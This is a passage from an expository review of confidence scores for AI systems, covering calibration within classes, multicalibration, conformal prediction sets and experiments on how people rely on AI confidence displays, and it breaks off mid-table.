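A good confidence score can distinguish forms within the class that are more likely to contain errors. Suppose an improved reader gives 0.80 to 125 of the handwritten forms and copies 100 of them correctly, and gives 0.20 to the other 125 and copies 25 correctly. The class rate is still 50%, but the area under the curve within the class is now 0.80. The clerk would find 100 of the 125 errors by checking the 125 low-scoring forms, compared with about 62 by checking 125 forms picked at random. She can use the class rate to decide whether to give handwritten forms to the reader at all, and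 the score to choose which finished copies to check.

The improved scores would also tell her the class rate if she averaged them, since half of them are 0.80 and half are 0.20. Averaging the original reader's scores for handwritten forms gives 0.80, which is 30 points too high. The average recovers the true rate when overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within the class:

Σ<sub>v</sub> P(score = *v* | class) × (*v* − accuracy at *v* in the class) = 0

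Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call scores accurate in expectation for a class if their average matches the share of cases in the class that the system gets right. Scores calibrated within the class always meet this condition, but uncalibrated scores can meet it too. If a system has a 50% chance of reading each handwritten form correctly, and it gives half the forms a score of 100% and the rest 0%, the average score is correct but each score is off by 50 percentage points.

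An office has to check a sample of handwritten forms to find out whether the form reader's scores are accurate for them, and that sample directly shows how often the form reader gets such forms right. Averaging the scores becomes useful for later, unchecked batches, as long as the scores remain accurate for handwritten forms.

### Multicalibration

One remedy is to require calibration within classes as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed this idea, called multicalibration, out of concern about discrimination. They describe a lender whose algorithm gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. That probability may be right on average for the community but too low for the members who are likely to repay.

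A score is multicalibrated for a collection of classes if it is calibrated within every one of them. For a class *S* and a score *v*, let *S<sub>v</sub>* be the members of *S* with that score, and let *p*<sub>i</sub>* be the true probability that answer *i* is right. The requirement is that

| *v* − average of *p*<sub>i</sub>* over *S<sub>v</sub>* | ≤ α

for every class and every score, where α is a chosen tolerance. The definition allows exceptions for up to a share α of each class, because some scores may be too rare to check.

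If the classes do not overlap, an engineer can simply recalibrate each one separately, and Chen and colleagues improved their models' scores in this way. But a typed form may also be a low-resolution scan, and correcting the scores for one class can upset them for another. The algorithm therefore makes repeated corrections:

1. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals, and give every input a starting score, such as the system's own confidence.
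2. For each class and interval, take the members of the class whose current scores lie in the interval. Unless there are too few of them, compare their average score with the share of correct answers in a labelled sample.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of every input in the set, keeping all scores between 0 and 1.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when a complete pass finds nothing to correct. Then replace the scores in each interval with their average.

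A common version of the algorithm starts with the set that has the largest product of its share of all inputs and its squared error. In the two-class example, this product is 0.25 × 0.30² = 0.0225 for handwritten forms and 0.75 × 0.10² = 0.0075 for typed ones. The algorithm first lowers the handwritten scores to 0.50, then raises the typed scores to 0.90. Each correction reduces the Brier score by that set's product, from 0.16 to 0.1375 and then to 0.13. Since the Brier score cannot fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop.

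Suppose that 150 of the typed forms are low-resolution scans, and the reader copies only 80% of these correctly. If low-resolution scans are one of the classes, the algorithm lowers these 150 scores from 0.90 to 0.80. The 600 typed forms still at 0.90 are then 92.5% correct, so the algorithm may raise their scores on its next pass. To score new forms, the office keeps a list of the corrections and applies them in order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

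Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that these corrections can make any existing predictor multicalibrated with almost no increase in its squared error, and that any large changes they make to its predictions improve accuracy. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that ordinary training sometimes produced low multicalibration error on tabular data, although correction usually reduced it further.

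The main requirement is labelled data. Adding classes requires relatively few extra labels, because each checked form counts towards every class it belongs to. More classes only increase the risk that the sample is unrepresentative for at least one of them. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound, the number of labelled examples grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, so going from 10 classes to 1,000 triples the logarithmic factor. Computing time, however, grows in direct proportion to the number of classes.

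The bound grows as the smallest class gets rarer. If that class makes up a share γ of the inputs, the bound is proportional to 1/γ<sup>3/2</sup>, so making the class four times rarer raises the bound eightfold.

Greater precision also requires more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) compares the number of examples needed to reduce calibration error to ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, ordinary calibration takes about 1/ε² examples and multicalibration about 1/ε³, so halving the error requires four times as much data for ordinary calibration and eight times as much for multicalibration. Ordinary calibration needs less data because a system can achieve it by giving every input the same score, equal to its overall accuracy.

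The 1/ε³ result applies when the number of classes may grow as the target error shrinks. With a fixed list of classes, an engineer can sort inputs by the combination of classes they belong to and count the correct answers for each combination. This again takes about 1/ε² examples, but ten overlapping classes can produce 1,024 combinations. Both results also weight errors by class size, so a class with 1% of the inputs can add at most 0.01 to the measured error, even if all its scores are completely wrong.

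### Finding useful classes for language models

An insurer's records list the branch and the type of form, but questions to a language model come without such labels. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) explains that classes still matter because a calibrated score could be too low for questions about state capitals and too high for requests for academic citations.

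The prompts were grouped into classes in two ways. The first method represented each prompt as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then grouped prompts with similar numbers. The second used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerned mathematics. The second method needs more computing, but a person can understand the resulting classes.

The original multicalibration algorithm worked poorly because it based its corrections on very few examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, four open models had an average Brier score of 0.305 before correction. Ordinary recalibration lowered it to 0.230, but the original multicalibration algorithm lowered it only to 0.252. Detommaso and colleagues then used more examples for each correction and stopped when the error on separate data no longer fell. This lowered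 the score to 0.225, slightly better than ordinary recalibration.

The difference was larger within some subjects. On law questions, the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.048 after ordinary recalibration and 0.009 after the improved multicalibration, which correspond to typical gaps of about 22 and 9 percentage points. The improved multicalibration did better in 12 of the 16 subject groups, but it did worse on religion, where its mean squared gap was 0.064, against 0.033 for ordinary recalibration.

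A score calibrated by topic can still mislead about a group of cases within a topic. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, multicalibrated scores for the open model Qwen3-8B by topic, then looked at computer-security questions with a confidence between 70% and 80%. The average confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right. But only 50.0% were right where the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning, compared with 90.6% of the other 53 answers. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

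These rates are almost the same as in the two-class example. Fedorova and colleagues chose the case as an illustration, and the percentages imply that the weaker group had only about 34 answers. But their wider results support the point. On four sets of questions, adding classes based on the model's reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% compared with using topics alone. They also proved that extra classes can help only if they reveal errors that the existing classes miss.

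A user cannot apply these reasoning classes in advance, because she learns whether the model goes back and forth between several answers only after it has worked on the question. The classes could improve error detection considerably without helping her anticipate which questions the model will get wrong.

### Estimating reliability on a class

The simplest way to estimate reliability on a class of cases is to tag past cases and count the correct ones. For example, an office can record whether each checked form was handwritten and which branch sent it, then calculate the share copied correctly for each tag.

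Another way is to use nearest neighbours. For each new form, software finds, say, the 20 most similar forms that someone has already checked and reports how many the reader copied correctly. This needs no fixed classes, but the clerk may learn little from "16 of the 20 most similar forms" about what those forms have in common.

The classes can also come from a second model that predicts the first one's errors. In *Beyond Predictions*, this model is a decision tree, and the cases that reach the same endpoint form a class.

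A search for weak classes can turn up some that look weak only by chance. Suppose an engineer tests a form reader on 20 separate classes of 20 forms each, and its true accuracy is 80% on all of them. There is almost an even chance that its measured accuracy will be 60% or less on at least one class. If the engineer reports the worst class from the same data, he will probably exaggerate the problem. Perez-Lebel and colleagues avoid this by finding the classes with one set of data and measuring their accuracy with another.

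None of these methods solves the reference class problem. Suppose the reader gets 50% of handwritten forms right and 85% of forms from the Leeds branch. The office cannot work out from these figures, or from their average, how likely the reader is to get a handwritten form from Leeds right. It has to look at handwritten forms from Leeds specifically, and it may have only 20. The reader might have copied 16 of those correctly, perhaps because Leeds asks customers to use block capitals.

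The observed rate of 80% is very uncertain. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for a true rate, based on the observed rate *r* and the number of cases *n*:

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

At 95% confidence (*z* = 1.96), the interval for 16 correct out of 20 is about 58% to 92%, so the reader could be as accurate on these forms as on typed ones, or only a little more accurate than on handwriting in general. With 160 correct out of 200, the interval would be 74% to 85%. Even 20 correct out of 20 would leave a range of 84% to 100%.

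A narrower class contains past cases that are more like the new one, but fewer of them. There is no general rule for how narrow the class should be. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) makes the choice explicit with a function β, which assigns each question and answer to a group, and requires the scores to be calibrated within each group. Its premise is that a user wants to know how often the system is right on similar questions and answers at the same confidence. The designer still has to choose β, and a different choice can give the same answer a different probability.

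Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that calibration on every possible class would essentially require perfect predictions, so they require it only for classes that a simple computation can identify, such as those defined by a combination of four attributes. A clerk deciding what to delegate can use only the classes she can recognise, and these may not include the ones that best expose the system's errors. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used decision trees to group images by activity inside the network, then had to inspect the images to work out that the groups seemed to differ in realism or artistic style.

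### When the inputs change

A change in the mix of inputs can make a confidence score wrong even when accuracy on each class stays the same. Suppose handwritten forms rise from a quarter of the total to half, and the reader still gets 50% of them right and 90% of the others. Overall accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, so the constant score of 0.80 is now 10 points too high. An office that knows the accuracy for each class and expects the new mix can predict this drop before it processes any of the forms.

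A class's accuracy rate becomes unreliable when the cases in the class change. The 50% for handwriting might combine 100 forms in block capitals, of which the reader copies 80% correctly, with 150 in joined-up writing, of which it copies 30% correctly. With 150 forms in block capitals and 100 in joined-up writing, the rate would be 60%. A new scanner could also change the reader's accuracy on every kind of form, and the office would not know until it checked some new copies. A confidence score, unlike the class rate, is calculated from the new scan, so it may fall if the image is poor, but good calibration on the old scans does not show that it will fall by the right amount.

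Perez-Lebel and colleagues trained a language model to recognise five topics in questions from Yahoo Answers, then tested it on those topics and five others. They found no evidence of grouping loss (differences in accuracy among cases given the same confidence score) on the familiar topics, but they did find it on the unfamiliar ones, even after recalibration.

Multicalibration does not remove this difficulty. Detommaso and colleagues warn that its guarantees hold only for prompts that follow the same distribution as the calibration data. Fedorova and colleagues tested their corrected scores on question sets they had not used to make the corrections. Each version worked best on the set used to correct it, although versions that used classes based on the model's reasoning transferred well. They suggest that signs in a model's reasoning may keep their meaning across domains better than topics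 do. Chemistry questions, for instance, may carry different risks in a trivia quiz than in a home project.

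## Experiments that show a confidence signal for each case

Most experiments that show a confidence signal for each case measure detection, because participants usually see an answer and decide whether to accept it.

### Income predictions with and without a score

In the first of two experiments by Zhang and colleagues, 72 crowd workers predicted whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. Few workers know much about incomes, so the researchers put a number from 0 to 10 next to each fact, showing how many out of ten people with that attribute earned more than $50,000. A correct final prediction earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents.

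The researchers varied whether participants saw the model's confidence score, whether they saw its prediction, and whether the model had access to marital status, the most informative fact. This made eight conditions with nine people in each. Everyone practised on 20 cases and then worked through 40, making their own prediction first each time. Participants who could see the model's prediction then chose between it and their own if the two differed. The rest decided whether to use the model's prediction without seeing it. After every case, participants learned whether they and the model had been right.

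Zhang and colleagues drew eight of the 40 cases from each ten-point band of model confidence between 50% and 100%, so that participants would see many uncertain ones. The model was 75% accurate on these cases, compared with 84% on ordinary test data. Participants working alone averaged 65%.

Participants who saw confidence scores used the model's prediction more often (p = .035), and the increase came from cases where the model's confidence was above 80%. Below 60%, they seemed to use it slightly less than participants without scores. The pattern was the same whether or not they could see the prediction. Telling participants that the model lacked marital status had no measurable effect on how often they used its prediction. This was reasonable, because leaving that fact out lowered the model's accuracy by only about one point.

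Final predictions were no more accurate with scores than without. Participants were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, so when they replaced a low-scoring prediction with their own, theirs was on average no better. The scores did change behaviour at high confidence, but participants and the model rarely disagreed there. The experiment could also have missed a small gain, because with 36 people in each group and 40 cases per person, chance alone could shift the result by about three percentage points either way.

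In the second experiment, the researchers showed nine new participants an explanation instead of a score. The explanation was a bar chart of how far each fact had pushed the model towards a high or low income. They compared this group with 18 earlier participants who had seen the same model's predictions, nine with scores and nine without. Participants switched to the model's answer more often with scores than with explanations (p < .001) or with neither (p = .011), and explanations made no detectable difference to switching. Accuracy did not differ among the three groups, but because the groups were so small, the margin of error is about twice as wide.

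Participants could have worked out the model's confidence from the chart, since a prediction is uncertain when the bars nearly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people instead looked at whether the main reason was sensible. In two low-confidence cases they reproduce, the main reason for predicting a high income was marital status, which would look sensible at any level of confidence.

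Neither experiment tested whether the scores taught participants where the model fails. The wording presented the score for one input as a rate for a group, "on individuals similar to this one", so some participants may have looked for what people with the same score had in common, but the researchers did not ask. They wrote that "confidence scores alone may be insufficient to foster a good mental model" and suggested that designers try explicit descriptions of the regions where a model has low confidence.

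Eighteen participants saw neither the score nor the prediction, so their choices are the closest measure of whether people can anticipate the model's failures. After practising with feedback, they had to decide from the facts about a person whether the model would do better than they would. Among the 36 participants without scores, including these 18, use of the model did not vary significantly with its confidence, which they could not see (p = .126). They may have learned nothing about where the model was weak, but they also had little reason to delegate selectively, since it was at least as good as they were at every confidence level. Neither experiment included a transfer test.

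### Labels that match or contradict the answer

The income model's scores matched outcomes well, but *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) deliberately included some confidence labels that did not. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each, hard enough that participants in a pilot solved only about 26% alone. After answering each puzzle, participants saw a simulated assistant's advice, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their answer.

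The researchers scripted the assistant to be right on ten of the 20 puzzles. Its confidence label matched the accuracy of its advice on eight puzzles (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one), contradicted it on seven, and was moderate on the other five. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets where the study reports them.

| Measure | Label fitted the advice | Label contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
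| Gain in accuracy after advice | +0.20 (0.18 to 0.23) | +0.02 (−0.00 to 0.04) |
| Automation bias | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.21) | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.62) |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 (0.45 to 0.66) | 6.29 (4.98 to 7.95) |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Automation bias is the ratio of how often participants gave up a right answer after wrong advice to how often they kept it. Conservatism bias is the ratio of how often participants kept a wrong answer after right advice to how often they corrected it. A ratio below 1 means the better outcome was more common. The conservatism bias of 6.29 therefore means that participants who started with a wrong answer usually ignored right advice when it was labeled low-confidence. Appropriate reliance is the share of cases in which participants used the advice well, for example by rejecting it when it was wrong.

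Fregosi and colleagues call the labels on single answers calibrated or miscalibrated, although calibration is a property of a group of answers. For wrong advice, "miscalibrated" means "labelled high" and "calibrated" means "labelled low", so automation bias was the same for high labels as for miscalibrated ones (0.46), and the same for low labels as for calibrated ones (0.14). The experiment shows that people follow a confident label, which helps them when the answer is right and harms them when it is wrong.

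The experiment does not show how people behave with a well calibrated assistant, because every participant used the same assistant, whose high and low confidence labels matched the outcome 8 times and contradicted it 7 times. People might have followed consistently informative labels more closely, or learned to ignore consistently useless ones. Each puzzle also had the same label for every participant, so differences in difficulty between puzzles could explain part of the gap in accuracy. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend randomising the order.

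The study measured detection and had no transfer test. The assistant made no errors on the first three puzzles, and the researchers randomized the order of the different kinds of advice after that. Participants therefore had no error boundary to learn, so a transfer test would have been pointless.

### An assistant that ranks its answers well

Li and Steyvers gave different people different assistants to find out whether an assistant with better discrimination could be more useful than one with better accuracy.

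Their mathematical model describes an ideal user who follows the assistant whenever it is more likely to be right than she is. Let *h* be her own chance of being right, the same on every case, and θ the assistant's accuracy. On the log-odds scale, where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the assistant's scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is *d*. The user's final accuracy is then

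θ[1 − Φ(*r*)] + *h*[θΦ(*r*) + (1 − θ)Φ(*r* + *d*)], with *r* = (logit *h* − logit θ)/*d* − *d*/2,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The first term counts the right answers she accepts from the assistant. The second counts the cases she keeps for herself and gets right. The assistant's AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2).

In the experiment, 110 people each completed 100 trials with one of five assistants. They watched coloured dots move down the screen for three seconds and judged which of four colours was most common. After giving an answer and their confidence in it, they saw the assistant's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, and could revise their own. The screen then showed the correct colour. The last column of the table applies the formula to a user who has a 55% chance of being right on every trial, which matches the participants' average accuracy.

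| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUROC | Participants before advice | Participants after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The assistant that was right 55% of the time helped people more than three of the four that were right 66% of the time. The odds of a correct final answer with those three were 0.49, 0.56 and 0.74 times the odds with the 55% assistant, and all three differences were significant. For example, if confidence scores were perfect, a user would always know when the 55% assistant was wrong. She would accept its right answers and get 55% of the other 45% right herself, for a total of about 80%. If the scores were uninformative, she could do no better than follow the 66% assistant every time.

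Participants came fairly close to the formula, so people can make good use of numbers that separate right answers from wrong ones. They had feedback on every trial, which most users of real systems lack. An ideal user could also have beaten the formula by accounting for how her own confidence varied from trial to trial.

This experiment also measured detection without testing transfer, and its task shows how much detection can improve without helping users anticipate errors. Participants' accuracy rose by 25 percentage points with the best assistant. Every animation contained 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of the others, so participants had little to help them tell one kind of case from another. Without the scores, they would have had almost no way to guess which animations the assistant would get wrong.

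### Displays that lower accuracy

A confidence display can also lower accuracy. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people sort pictures distorted with eight levels of noise into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. Each participant classified 192 pictures, first alone and then with advice from one of three image classifiers. One classifier was less accurate than the average person, one about as accurate and one more accurate.

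For 66 participants, the advice coloured the category buttons in shades of green, darker where the classifier's confidence was higher. The other 69 saw only its top choice, always in the same green. The effect of the display depended on the classifier:

| Classifier | Odds of a correct final answer with the display | Odds of changing one's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 23% lower (10% to 36%) | 56% higher (42% to 73%) |
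| About as accurate | no significant effect | 41% higher (27% to 56%) |
| More accurate than people | 14% higher (2% to 28%) | 30% lower (17% to 45%) |

These figures are changes in odds, so the changes in accuracy are smaller. If people were right 70% of the time without the display, 23% lower odds would mean 64% accuracy and 14% higher odds would mean 73%. In every condition, participants were still more accurate on average after the advice than before it.

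Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst classifier's confidence scores misled people because those scores were also the worst calibrated. They could not separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy, because accuracy and calibration error varied together across the three classifiers. The display with confidence scores also showed several possible categories instead of one, so a participant looking at a blurred animal might change her answer because the display listed "bear," which she had not considered.

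Confidence displays may also discourage checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people judged whether AI-written sentences were factually correct. Participants relied too much on assistance that included the AI's verdict and its confidence, but not on assistance that showed only search results and selected evidence. Because the first kind of assistance included both the verdict and the confidence, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the confidence.

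The noisy pictures would have suited a study of anticipation, because noise affects a classifier's accuracy, people can see it, and participants learned the right category after each picture. After 192 trials, some participants may well have known how much distortion made their classifier unreliable. But the researchers measured only whether people changed their answers and whether their final answers were right, which are measures of detection, and they never withdrew the display from those who had it. People changed their answers more often on noisier pictures, but that could simply mean they were less sure of their own answers.

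### Whether the score fits the user's own confidence

A well calibrated score can mislead someone who combines it sensibly with her own judgement. Suppose that half of the forms with a score of 0.70 look fine to a clerk and half look doubtful. The system's copies of the forms that look fine are right 60% of the time, and its copies of the doubtful ones 80%, perhaps because it handles messy forms better than she expects. The score is calibrated, but a clerk who trusts a copy more when both the score and her own impression favour it will put more trust in the less accurate copies.

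Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez developed a theory of this problem in 2023, under the name of human-aligned calibration, and tested it with a card game. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, measure the misfit by the maximum alignment error:

MAE = max [P(Y = 1 | A = *a*, H = *h*) − P(Y = 1 | A = *a*′, H = *h*′)], over all *a* ≤ *a*′ and *h* ≤ *h*′.

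Y = 1 means that the outcome occurs, A is the system's confidence in it and H is the user's. The formula compares pairs of situations in which the system and the user are both at least as confident in the second as in the first. The error is zero if the outcome is never less likely in the second situation. In the clerk's case it is 0.20. According to the theory, this error limits how well a person can do if she always leans further towards an outcome when either confidence rises.

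In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones. They guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and stated how confident they were that it was red. Then they saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. Players won a point for a correct final guess and lost a point for a wrong one. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. For every probability it displayed, the share of red cards was somewhat larger in half the piles and smaller by the same amount in the other half.

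The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards players saw. One group of 99 saw an unbiased sample. A second group of 102 saw a sample biased towards the AI's number. When a pile was redder than that number indicated, these players tended to see too many black cards, so at any given number, players who felt surer of red tended to have piles with fewer reds. A third group of 100 saw a sample biased away from the AI's number. Another 100 players saw cards like those of the worst-aligned group, but with adjusted AI numbers.

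| Cards shown | Maximum alignment error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the AI's number | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Biased towards the AI's number | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Biased towards it, AI's numbers adjusted | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Of the three groups without adjustment, the worst aligned had the lowest ECE. The AI was designed to be equally calibrated across groups, so the differences in ECE are probably due to rounding and chance, but they show that ECE does not measure alignment.

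Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then looked at rounds in which players had first guessed the less common colour in the pile. Players in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to finish with the more common colour than those in the worst-aligned group. The odds in favour of this difference were more than 100 to 1.

The experiment's design may explain this result. In a pile with slightly more red cards than black, the AI might give red a probability just below one half. A player whose sample leans towards the AI's number sees too many black cards and is likely to make the same mistake as the AI, while a player whose sample leans away from it sees mostly red and starts with the right answer. In this second group, whenever the biased sample favoured the wrong colour, the AI's number favoured the right one. Part of the 15 points therefore comes from the AI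 being right more often when players needed help. Zhang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the lack of a gain in their study.

For the last group, the researchers adjusted the AI's number using a form of multicalibration, with four levels of the player's own stated confidence as the classes. Within each level, they sorted rounds played by another 302 recruits into five bins by the AI's number, then replaced that number with the average share of red cards in the bin. Players with the adjusted numbers chose the more common colour about 2 percentage points more often, whether their first guess had been right or wrong. The evidence was again overwhelming when the first guess had been right, but only 2.59 to 1 when it had been wrong. A real system could use this method only if users stated their own confidence before seeing the system's.

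This experiment showed players the AI's confidence in every round and measured their decisions in that round. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suggest that with more rounds, players might learn in which games to trust themselves and in which to trust the AI. That would be a kind of anticipation, but they did not test it.

### Prediction sets

A system can give a set of possible answers, such as "7 or 1" for a handwritten digit, instead of one answer with a score. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the right answer with a chosen frequency. A long set shows the user that the system is unsure and what the alternatives are.

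*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure. Suppose an office has 99 labelled digits and wants sets that miss the right digit at most 10% of the time.

1. For each labelled digit, subtract from 1 the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. The result is large when the classifier did badly.
2. Arrange the 99 results in order and take the one in place ⌈(99 + 1) × 0.90⌉ = 90, counting from the smallest. Say it is 0.85.
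3. For each new digit, include every answer for which 1 minus the probability is below 0.85, which means every answer with a probability above 0.15.

If the classifier gives a new digit probabilities of 0.67 for "7", 0.24 for "1" and 0.09 for "4", the set contains 7 and 1. The procedure works even if the probabilities are badly calibrated. As long as the new digit comes from the same source as the other 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the results are put in order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. In symbols, P(*y* ∈ C(*x*)) ≥ 1 − α, where C(*x*) is the set for input *x* and α is the permitted error rate, here 0.10.

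That probability is an average over all inputs, because the office has used one threshold for everything and the argument about places in the order treats the new digit as a random draw from the whole pile. If three quarters of the digits are neatly written, the sets might contain the right answer for 97% of the neat ones and only 69% of the untidy ones, and the overall rate would still be 90%. A clerk who reads "90%" next to a set for an untidy digit can be misled as badly as one who reads a calibrated score of 0.80 on a handwritten form.

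Cresswell and colleagues tested the sets on 450 people, 50 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions. Participants named everyday objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in online comments, or said what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the three-answer lists and the conformal sets for how often they contained the right answer, and told participants the rate.

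People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three fixed answers on every task, by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations of participants' accuracy. All three differences were significant. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. Conformal sets were shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, and helped most when they contained only one. In a follow-up with longer sets for emotions, accuracy fell to 56.9%, largely because fewer of the sets had a single answer. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

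On emotions and names, the model's top answer was right more often than participants were with any kind of help. It was right on 67.2% of the emotions, for instance. Participants working without help did worse on cases for which the model would have produced longer sets. As with the income predictions, the system mostly gave warnings on cases where people could do little to improve on its answer.

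In the object task, the model was poor at recognising some objects, including bandages, batteries and buckets, and on these, people with conformal sets tended to do worse than people working alone. Participants saw the right answer after each photograph, so they could in principle have learned to distrust the model on batteries. But they saw each photograph for only a fifth of a second, so they may not have known which ones showed batteries when they had to decide whether to trust the model. The researchers did not plan the comparison by class in advance and made no claim of significance for it. Their trial measured the accuracy of decisions made with a set on the screen and included no transfer test.

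Engineers can make the coverage guarantee hold for each known group of cases by setting a separate threshold for each. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found that this made the help people got from prediction sets less equal across groups. In experiments on three tasks, the sets usually improved people's accuracy, but on two tasks they improved it more for some groups than for others. Equalising coverage widened that gap and created one on the third task. For some groups on which the model was less accurate, people did worse with the equalised sets than with no help. One plausible reason is that groups on which the model is less accurate need longer sets to reach the same coverage, and longer sets are less useful.

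The benefit of conformal sets over simpler displays also depends on the case. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) compared the sets with displays of the model's top answer or top few answers in a large online experiment. On easy images, people with conformal sets were no more accurate than people with the simpler displays, and sometimes less accurate. The sets had some advantage on images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were short. The coverage guarantee may not hold for those images, because it assumes that new inputs resemble the labelled ones.

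A set also leaves the user more to work out than a probability does. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that people can use a calibrated probability directly to calculate what to do, whereas the best way to use a conformal set is not well defined. A clerk who knows that "7" has a 67% chance of being correct can weigh the harm from an error against the time needed to check. If she sees only "7 or 1", and knows that such sets contain the correct digit 90% of the time, she cannot tell whether the two digits are equally likely or one is almost certain.

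## Experiments that tell users how the system does on similar cases

A system's overall accuracy is also a class reliability estimate, where the class is everything the system handles. Suppliers can state it once, before anyone starts work. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran large randomised experiments on how lay people respond to this number. They measured trust by how often people changed a prediction to match the model's, and also asked people how much they trusted the model. Trust depended on both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people saw for themselves, and the effect of the stated accuracy could change with the accuracy they saw. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, add that the effect of the stated accuracy faded quickly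 once people had watched the model work.

People may ignore a system's stated accuracy because they don't understand it. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used familiar comparisons to explain it. Participants understood the accuracy better, but this did not necessarily improve their reliance on the system or the performance of the human-AI team. This is unsurprising, because an overall figure is the same for every case and so gives users no reason to trust the system more on some cases than on others.

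### Accuracy on similar individuals

*Beyond Predictions*, by Tina Behzad and three colleagues, compares overall accuracy, confidence scores and class reliability in one experiment with 272 people. Participants saw facts about a person from 2018 Californian survey data, such as age, education and weekly working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000. They did ten practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus. After every decision, they learned whether they were right.

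One group worked without help. The other four saw predictions from a random forest that was right on 32 of the 40 cases. The first saw only the predictions. The second was also told at the start that the AI was 80% accurate. The third saw a confidence score with each prediction, and the fourth saw the AI's "accuracy for similar individuals" next to its overall accuracy.

The researchers grouped similar individuals using a decision tree that predicted the forest's mistakes. Each endpoint of the tree was one group. To train the tree, they took the forest's training data, replaced each person's income with a label for whether the forest had predicted it correctly, and balanced the data so that both labels were equally common. The screen showed the share of people in the same group whose income the forest had predicted correctly.

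These groups were a rough guide to the forest's errors. The tree had 517 nodes, about 259 of them endpoints, yet it was only 66% accurate at distinguishing the forest's right predictions from its wrong ones. The displayed rates may also have been too high. The forest was right on 90% of its training data but only 80% of new data, and the researchers do not say which they used to calculate the rates.

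| Condition | Mean score | Correct out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No helper | 0.780 | 31.2 |
| AI's answer only | 0.790 | 31.6 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 0.796 | 31.8 |
| Answer and confidence score | 0.825 | 33.0 |
| Answer and class reliability | 0.815 | 32.6 |

Always following the AI would have scored 0.800, and only the last two groups did better than that. Both also did significantly better than the group without a helper, but the researchers recruited that group separately and randomised only the other four, so the answer-only group is a fairer comparison. The confidence group scored 3.5 percentage points higher than the answer-only group. Judging by the published spread of scores, that lead is about two standard errors, which is borderline significant. The class reliability group's lead of 2.5 points is about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

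The main results are for the AI's eight wrong answers. The confidence score and the class rate were both above 80% on four of them, which was misleading, and both below 80% on the other four, which was a fair warning. The table gives the odds of following the AI relative to the answer-only group, with 95% intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

| AI's answer | With overall accuracy | With confidence | With class reliability |
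|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.7) | 2.1 (1.5 to 2.8) | 2.2 (1.7 to 3.0) |
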